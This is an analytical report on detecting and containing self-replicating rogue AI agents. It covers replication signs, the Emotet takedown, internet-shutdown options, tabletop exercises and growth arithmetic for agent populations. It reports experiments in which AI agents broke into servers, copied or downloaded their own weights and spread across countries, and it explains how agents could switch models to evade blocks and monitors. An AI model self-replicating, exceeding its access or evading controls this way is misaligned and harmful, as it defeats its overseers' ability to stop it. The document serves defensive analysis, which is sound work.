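| Switch | Trace that ends | Trace that begins |
|---|---|---|
| From one provider to another | Queries to the first provider | Queries to the second provider |
| From a provider to the agent's own model | Queries to the provider | A large transfer, then heavy GPU use |
| From the agent's own model to a provider | Heavy GPU use | Regular queries and, usually, payments |
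| From one local model to another | The old model's file, if the agent deletes it | Another large transfer |
| From one scaffold to another | The old scaffold's habits | A small download and the new scaffold's habits |

The transfer is conspicuous but brief. Moving 119 GB takes about 16 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. Air and colleagues note that a finished copy needs nothing from outside, so a defender who missed the transfer would have to look for other signs, such as GPU use.

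The weights may also come from outside the network. In most successful runs, Palisade's agents copied them from the machine they were already on, but in some runs they downloaded them from Hugging Face without being told to. Claude Opus 4.6 did this most often. A monitor that only counted data sent from one company computer to another would have missed those downloads.

### Signs of replication

Air and colleagues list four signs that a self-replicating agent produces: large file transfers, unusual patterns of GPU use, newly started programs for running a model, and scanning of the network for other machines. The first three come mainly from self-hosted agents, because a provider-dependent agent can copy itself with a few small text files. Scanning doesn't depend on where the model runs, but an agent that already knows which machine to move to may not need to scan.

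Detection is harder in practice, and Air and colleagues give four reasons:

- **The transfers varied.** The agents had no fixed method of moving the weights.
- **The copies varied.** Each agent set up its copy in its own way, so the files and settings differed from machine to machine.
- **Lawful work looks the same.** Companies that develop AI routinely move large models and run them on GPUs.
- **Copies appear quickly.** Each one took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant.

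The first two reasons are mainly problems for signatures. They are less of a problem for a monitor that measures how much data moves, because the agent has to move about 119 GB whatever method it uses.

A bigger problem is that lawful transfers can look like the agent's, especially on the networks where the agent is most likely to go. A 119 GB transfer to an unfamiliar machine would stand out in an accountant's office, but the office probably has no computer that could run the model. A machine with suitable GPUs is more likely to belong to an organisation that moves models around every week. The security specialist who thought such a transfer would be very easy to notice is right about most networks, but perhaps not about those with machines that could run the model.

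The gap between one hour and 10 days may be less alarming than it looks, because agents can only copy themselves to servers that have suitable GPUs and that they can find and break into. Air and colleagues think finding these servers is probably the main obstacle. If every copy made another copy each hour, one agent would become 1,024 in ten hours, but this would require more than a thousand such servers. Palisade's agents didn't have to search for servers because they already had each target's address.

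Defenders can also slow the copying down. If a company limited each machine to sending to or receiving from unapproved addresses 10 GB a day, copying 119 GB would take about 12 days, slightly longer than the median detection time. Slow transfers may also fail. When Palisade's agents broke in but didn't finish, it was usually because the transfer timed out or the agent ran out of room for text. Against the second target, only 22 of the 49 agents that found the model files copied them.

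A limit like this works against any large model, but less well against small ones. The compressed 13.5 GB version of Qwen3.6-27B would take about a day and a half to transfer under the limit. The company would also have to approve the transfers its own staff need to make.

### The Emotet takedown

In 2021, police took down Emotet, a botnet (a network of infected machines), without relying on the code those machines ran. Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details. Its operators later used it to break into computers through infected email attachments, and sold the access to other criminals. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) explains that many such botnets change their code each time they run, so antivirus software has more trouble recognising them. Emotet could therefore already do something similar to an agent switching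 its model or scaffold.

Computers infected with Emotet received commands from several hundred servers around the world, no matter how often the malware's code changed. Investigators spent nearly two years mapping these servers, according to the National Crime Agency's *NCA in international takedown of notorious malware Emotet* (2021). Authorities from eight countries took control of the servers on 26 January 2021.

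The authorities used the servers before retiring them. According to the Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, foreign police working with the FBI replaced the malware on servers in their countries with a file of their own. Infected computers downloaded the file during a routine Emotet update, and it stopped the operators from communicating with those computers. It did not remove other malware that had been installed through Emotet. The servers' records indicated that about 1.6 million computers were infected between April 2020 and January 2021.

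The FBI also told more than 20 American hosting companies about addresses on their networks that Emotet's operators had compromised, and alerted authorities in over 50 countries. Many of the servers that spread Emotet hosted ordinary websites whose owners seemed unaware of it. Removing such a server would harm an innocent customer, so the hosting company may have to clean it instead.

On 25 April 2021, police had Emotet uninstall itself from all the infected computers (The Record, *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*, 2021). *Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021) reports that Emotet's emails reappeared on 15 November, almost ten months after the January takedown. Duncan had seen no new Emotet since the weeks after that takedown.

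Emotet came back when another botnet, TrickBot, installed it on computers that TrickBot had already infected. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point report that companies working together took down 94% of TrickBot's core servers in October 2020, but that it still infected more than 140,000 victims over the next 11 months. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites researchers who traced Emotet's return largely to the people behind Conti, a ransomware group.

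The new network was smaller. Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022) counted about 130,000 infected computers in 179 countries between November 2021 and early March 2022. That is 8% of the earlier 1.6 million, although the earlier count covered more than twice as many months. The operators had also changed how Emotet encrypted its traffic.

Lumen runs part of the internet's backbone, and its Black Lotus Labs discarded traffic to some of the new control servers. Control servers were active for 29 days on average, so anyone blocking them had to keep updating their blocklists. The takedown stopped Emotet for almost ten months and left its network weaker for some time afterwards. That is a good result for a single operation, but it took two years to prepare.

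### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

Police who controlled a few hundred of Emotet's central servers could reach over a million computers. A population of self-hosted agents may have no such centre. If every agent carries its own model and instructions, shutting one down has no effect on the others. Provider-dependent agents are more like Emotet because they all rely on a few companies for their models, but the servers belong to lawful businesses, and the agents can switch from one company to another.

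Unlike the seizure, the mass uninstall would be switch-sensitive if used against rogue agents. Police could send one file to every infected computer because all of them ran Emotet's update routine. Agents that had moved to different scaffolds would have no update routine in common.

Another difference is that nobody had a lawful reason to run Emotet, so police could remove it wherever they found it. If a computer's owner also runs a lawful agent with the same scaffold and model as the rogue agent, police would first have to tell the two apart.

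Emotet's human operators make it harder to compare with a rogue agent. Emotet returned because people who had escaped the police operation wanted it back and knew other criminals who could help. A rogue agent with no human operators would have nobody to bring it back, so if defenders removed every copy, it might be gone for good. But police would have nobody to arrest, and one surviving copy might be able to rebuild the population by itself. It could also choose new methods of attack, whereas Emotet's developers had to write them.

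### Shutting down the internet

If rogue agents spread too widely to remove server by server, a government might consider shutting down the internet. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three ways to do this for RAND, an American research organisation. He assumed an extreme case, in which a rogue AI was spreading around the world and an imminent catastrophe was likely, and he looked for measures that the United States could take quickly and alone.

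The first control targets routing. The internet consists of roughly 200,000 separate networks, which exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If all the largest networks, known as Tier 1, withdrew this information at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But many Tier 1 operators are outside the United States, and nobody publishes a full list of them. Monitoring systems would also detect the change and might reverse it automatically.

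Another option is to shut down the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer considers shutting down the system more practical than the attack on routing. But nearly 2,000 copies of the root servers exist, and many other computers store recent answers, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. A capable AI could also avoid lookups by using the numerical addresses directly.

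Governments could also disconnect the physical links. Undersea cables reportedly carry more than 99% of the internet traffic between continents. A few large exchange points, the buildings where networks connect, carry a disproportionate share of international traffic. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and certain groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, because there are more than 1,000 exchanges and 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private links between companies.

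The internet's redundancy therefore prevents a complete shutdown. A partial shutdown could still slow the agents' spread and make coordination harder. It would affect provider-dependent agents most, since they would lose access to their models whenever the connection failed. A self-hosted agent would keep running on its own machine. Vermeer stresses that a shutdown would contain a rogue AI but not eradicate it.

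Losing the internet would do immense damage to everyone else, because banking, public safety, traffic control, military operations and the control systems of power and water plants rely on it to some degree. People would also have to organise the clean-up without it.

Vermeer also considers nuclear explosions in space, which could damage electronics on the ground. But covering an area the size of the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 of them, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for an attack. AI tools that hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power seem more promising to him, but they remain speculative and could get out of control themselves.

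He left out local measures such as segmentation and cutting power to data centres because they lack global reach, but he says they are likely to be critical parts of an overall strategy. He also recommends agreeing on plans with other countries beforehand, so that each can act locally and quickly in a crisis. He assumes an extremely capable AI, which makes the network measures look less effective than they might be against the agents of 2026, some of which could be unable to operate without domain names or a provider.

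### Deciding under pressure

Someone has to decide to use a control, even one that works on any model. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that RAND began running in spring 2025 to test how such decisions might go. The participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first half of each exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

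The participants' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted an assertive response to deter or pre-empt further moves, for instance around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work closely with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both, so they greatly valued finding out quickly who was behind the attack. Not knowing whether more attacks were coming made them favour more aggressive and disruptive measures rather than waiting.

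They also looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever the attacker was. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles, and isolating data centres that might be compromised, which works on any model.

Participants in every exercise wanted to shut down the riskiest systems without shutting down everything, but they rated the government's ability to do this as poor. They did not know which infrastructure was most vulnerable or how best to disconnect it, and fell back on the government's general list of critical sectors. Private companies, some of them foreign, build and run many of these systems. Some participants suggested building physical shutdown switches into the systems, while others raised concerns about security and civil rights.

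These findings are informed opinions rather than measurements. About two-thirds of the 50 participants were analysts, and 17 were current or former government officials. In RAND's scenario, the agents had already spread almost everywhere, which helps explain why many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. Smith and colleagues report that participants wanted a detailed response plan before any such crisis. For network controls, that plan would need to cover which connections to cut first, who can give the order, and how hospitals and power stations would keep working without those connections.

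## What happens when a partial block falls on a mixed population of agents?

A partial block reduces a population of agents but rarely eliminates it. The agents the block misses keep copying themselves, and if they copy fast enough, the population can return to its old size within hours. By then, it consists only of agents the same block cannot stop. A control on something every agent needs can work better because it may slow all of them enough for the population to shrink. Nobody has yet confirmed a self-sustaining population of rogue agents, so the arithmetic only illustrates how one might respond.

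### How a block selects the survivors

Suppose there are 1,000 rogue agents, 950 on model A and 50 on model B, and each new copy runs the same model as its parent. The provider of model A blocks all 950. The other 50 keep copying themselves, and when the population reaches 1,000 again, every agent runs model B. The population has in effect switched models through what biologists call selection, although no single agent has switched. A second block by the provider of model A would have no effect.

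The time this takes depends on how fast the survivors multiply and how many there are:

recovery time = doubling time × log₂(1 ÷ surviving share)

The logarithm counts how often the survivors have to double. If 5% survive, they have to grow twentyfold, which takes 4.3 doublings.

Air and colleagues' agent copied itself across three machines, taking about 54 minutes per copy. A population that doubled that fast would recover from a 95% block in about four hours. Zhou and Freeman expect agents on household devices to take days to double. At three days per doubling, recovery would take 13 days.

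| Share that survives | Doublings needed | At 54 minutes each | At three days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 54 minutes | 3 days |
| 20% | 2.3 | 2.1 hours | 7 days |
| 5% | 4.3 | 3.9 hours | 13 days |
| 1% | 6.6 | 6.0 hours | 20 days |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 9.0 hours | 30 days |

A more thorough block delays recovery only slightly. Removing 99% of the agents instead of 95% takes a lot more work, but the survivors need only 2.3 more doublings to restore the population.

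The 54-minute figure comes from a single successful run, and the same model failed in two-thirds of its runs against the first target. If each attempt took 54 minutes and 33% succeeded, the population would double every 2.2 hours and recover in about nine and a half hours. Recovery would be even slower if the survivors ran a weaker model.

If a tenth of the 950 blocked agents managed to switch to model B, 145 agents would survive instead of 50, and the population would need only 2.8 doublings to recover. The blocked agents may also leave behind poorly secured servers that the survivors can take over. If such servers are scarce, the survivors could grow faster after the block than before it, unless somebody secures the servers first.

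A block enforced in only some countries is also partial. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the agent in this run moved between countries as easily as within one region, which Palisade Research calls a jurisdictional nightmare for anyone trying to shut it down. The run ended with working agents in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. If three of those countries had shut theirs down within a day and the fourth had taken a week, the remaining agent would have needed two doublings to replace the others.

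### How fast could a population grow?

Palisade also built a public simulator that extrapolates from its replication experiment. It uses the measured copying times and success rates, and every copy can make further copies. According to The Decoder, one simulated agent based on Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies within twelve hours.

A simple calculation gives about the same number. An agent that needs 45 minutes per copy, the middle of the measured range, can make 16 attempts in twelve hours. If every agent succeeds 81% of the time, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, one agent becomes about 13,000 (1.81¹⁶).

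The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets that are as weakly defended as the test machines and whose addresses the agents already know. Palisade stresses that the result is an upper limit rather than a realistic forecast.

The number also seems to hold only if every copy performs as well as the original. But the copies that Claude Opus 4.6 installed ran a Qwen model, which succeeded in only 19% of its own runs. At that rate, one agent would become about 16 in twelve hours. If agents succeeded 81% of the time on suitable targets, but only one target in ten was suitable, one agent would become three or four.

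Cutting the success rate to a tenth therefore cuts the population at twelve hours by a factor of almost 4,000. This is the main argument for controls that make every attempt harder, even if none of them stops an agent outright.

### Controls on a shared need

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by the average number of people each patient infects. The equivalent for agents, R, is the average number of successful copies an agent makes before somebody removes it. A population grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1.

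Suppose each agent of one variant leaves 1.5 copies on average and each agent of a slower variant leaves 1.2. If defenders cut both variants' copying success by 40%, the averages fall to 0.9 and 0.72, both below 1, so both variants decline.

| Measure | R of the faster variant | R of the slower variant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.2 | Both grow |
| Block on the faster variant's model | 0 | 1.2 | The slower variant grows |
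| Control that cuts all copying by 40% | 0.9 | 0.72 | Both decline |
| The same control, but the slower variant avoids it | 0.9 | 1.2 | The slower variant grows |

A control that prevents a share *c* of copies reduces R to R × (1 − *c*), which is below 1 when *c* is greater than 1 − 1/R. R here must be that of the fastest variant, because a control that prevents enough copies of that variant is sufficient for all the others. The control must prevent more than a third of copies if R is 1.5, more than two-thirds if R is 3, and more than 90% if R is 10. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate what share of a population must be immune to stop a disease.

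A cut just above the threshold shrinks the population slowly. With a 40% cut, which brings R to 0.9, a population of 1,000 would still number about 350 after ten generations. A 50% cut would bring R to 0.75 and leave about 56.

R also depends on how long agents survive. If an agent makes copies at a steady rate, removing it in half the time lowers R as much as halving its success rate. Quick removal matters because R could be far above 1.5. An agent that made an attempt every 54 minutes and succeeded 33% of the time would leave one copy every 2.7 hours. If a company needed ten days to notice it, the agent could leave 88 copies, and defenders would have to prevent about 99% of them to bring R below 1. A shortage of targets would probably limit the agent long before its 88th copy, but if the company found it within two hours, R would be below 1 even without that limit.

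Defenders can disable the copies of a self-copying agent gradually, because agents disappear faster than new ones replace them as long as R stays below 1. They eventually have to disable every copy, which is why Air and colleagues warn that nobody can contain such an agent at a single point.

### When some variants avoid the control

The cut in R has to be large enough for each variant, because a cut that is large enough on average can still leave one variant growing. Suppose that 99% of agents rent their servers and 1% run on hijacked machines. A perfect payment control would stop all the renters but leave the hijackers' R unchanged. As with any other partial block, the population would recover, here after the hijackers doubled 6.6 times.

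The self-hosted worm that Guan and colleagues built would avoid a block by providers in the same way. Agents that hide unusually well can also avoid removal. If a few survive for months, they can keep copying themselves while R looks low for the whole population.

Some variants may only partly avoid a control. Tom's Hardware describes a possible hybrid that uses conventional code for routine work and calls a model only when something unexpected happens. Making models scarcer or slower would hinder this hybrid much less than it would hinder an agent that queries a model at every step.

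Safeguards built into every model would restrain all the agents in a mixed population if the safeguards lasted. But Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests AI models, told Engadget that there are many ideas for preventing an open-weight model from acting as a worm, none of them robust so far.

Controls on machines and connections leave fewer gaps, since every agent has to run somewhere and needs a connection to spread. Botnet researcher Michael Bailey recommends patching devices, isolating them and using good passwords, as security teams have done for decades. Internet service providers can also quarantine infected homes by notifying the customer and then limiting the connection to a short list of safe websites. Engadget reports that providers did this to great effect against Mirai, a 2016 botnet of routers and cameras. A quarantined agent could keep running on the device but could not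 reach new victims, whatever model it used. The quarantine would not affect agents on rented servers.

### Would most variants die out anyway?

Selection requires survivors that can keep copying themselves, and most of today's agents may be too weak for that. In one version of Palisade's experiment, each new copy had to start the next attack by itself. Qwen3.5-122B managed this in 2 of 32 runs and the smaller Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16, or about 6% each. At that rate, an agent needs 16 attempts on average to produce one successor. If an attempt takes an hour, the agent has to stay undetected for 16 hours and find a new target each time. GPT-5.1 never installed a working copy in the 85 runs in which it didn't refuse.

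Tom's Hardware reports that the small models Zhou and Freeman tested failed to get useful help from a larger model, even when they had the means to ask. Security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly says in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that the test environments are often "like soft jelly". He thinks the results might look far less scary in a real company with even a medium level of monitoring.

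Small populations can also die out by chance. If each agent independently makes a Poisson-distributed number of copies with a mean of 1.2, a population that starts with one agent has about a 69% chance of dying out, even though R is above 1. With five agents the chance is about 15%, and with 50 it is practically zero. The recovery formula is therefore too pessimistic when only a handful of agents survive a block.

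But weak variants may not stay weak. Notes from earlier copies raised a small model's success rate at setting up a model from 45% to between 61% and 84%, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*. If this step was what held back a variant with an R of 0.8, the same proportional improvement would raise its R to between 1.1 and 1.5, and a shrinking population would start to grow without any change of model. Defenders who aim for an R just below 1 have no margin for such an improvement.

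### Fast blocks first, lasting controls behind them

A narrow block can take effect sooner than a shared control. A provider can revoke a key within minutes, while patching thousands of devices can take weeks. A narrow block can therefore be useful even if the agent population later recovers from it.

Suppose that 1,000 agents double every three days and that defenders need two weeks to put a shared control in place. Without a block, they would face about 25,000 agents by then. If a block removed 95% on the first day, they would face about 1,300. That is still more than the original 1,000, but defenders would have about a twentieth as many agents to clean up. If the agents doubled every 54 minutes, the same block would delay their growth by only four hours, so the shared controls would have to be in place beforehand.

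Blocks work best early, while nearly all the agents run one model. If the agents were spread evenly over five models, blocking one would leave 80% of them, and a population that doubles every three days would recover in a day. Human-written malware tends to diversify slowly. Mirai infected many kinds of device, but people had to adapt it to each new chip architecture. Bailey expects AI to automate that work, although he doesn't think Anthropic demonstrated this convincingly. If he is right, the period in which one block catches almost everything will be shorter for AI agents than for Mirai.

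When defenders have two blocks ready, they should usually apply them together. Suppose each block misses 5% of agents, and escaping one doesn't make an agent more likely to escape the other. Together they would leave 0.25%, or two or three agents out of 1,000. With an R of 1.2, these would have a nearly even chance of dying out. If defenders instead let the population recover from the first block before applying the second, about 50 agents would survive the second, all immune to both.

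Doctors treat tuberculosis and HIV with several drugs at once for the same reason. A microbe that resists one drug usually dies from another, whereas giving the drugs one after another lets microbes that resist the current drug multiply before the next one starts. Some farmers likewise grow crops that produce two insect toxins. This works much less well if the insects already resist one of the toxins, or if a single trait protects them from both.

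Rogue agents could run their own models, which would let them escape every provider's block at once. Defenders should therefore combine a provider's block with a measure that fails for a different reason, such as securing the GPU servers that a self-hosted agent would need.

The medical comparison probably makes combined measures look better than they would be against agents. Microbes become resistant by chance, but a capable agent could look for another model as soon as its first one stopped responding, and a person could help it. The malware record is also hard to interpret. The police operation against Emotet combined several measures, but nobody can say how much sooner the botnet would have returned if police had only seized the servers.
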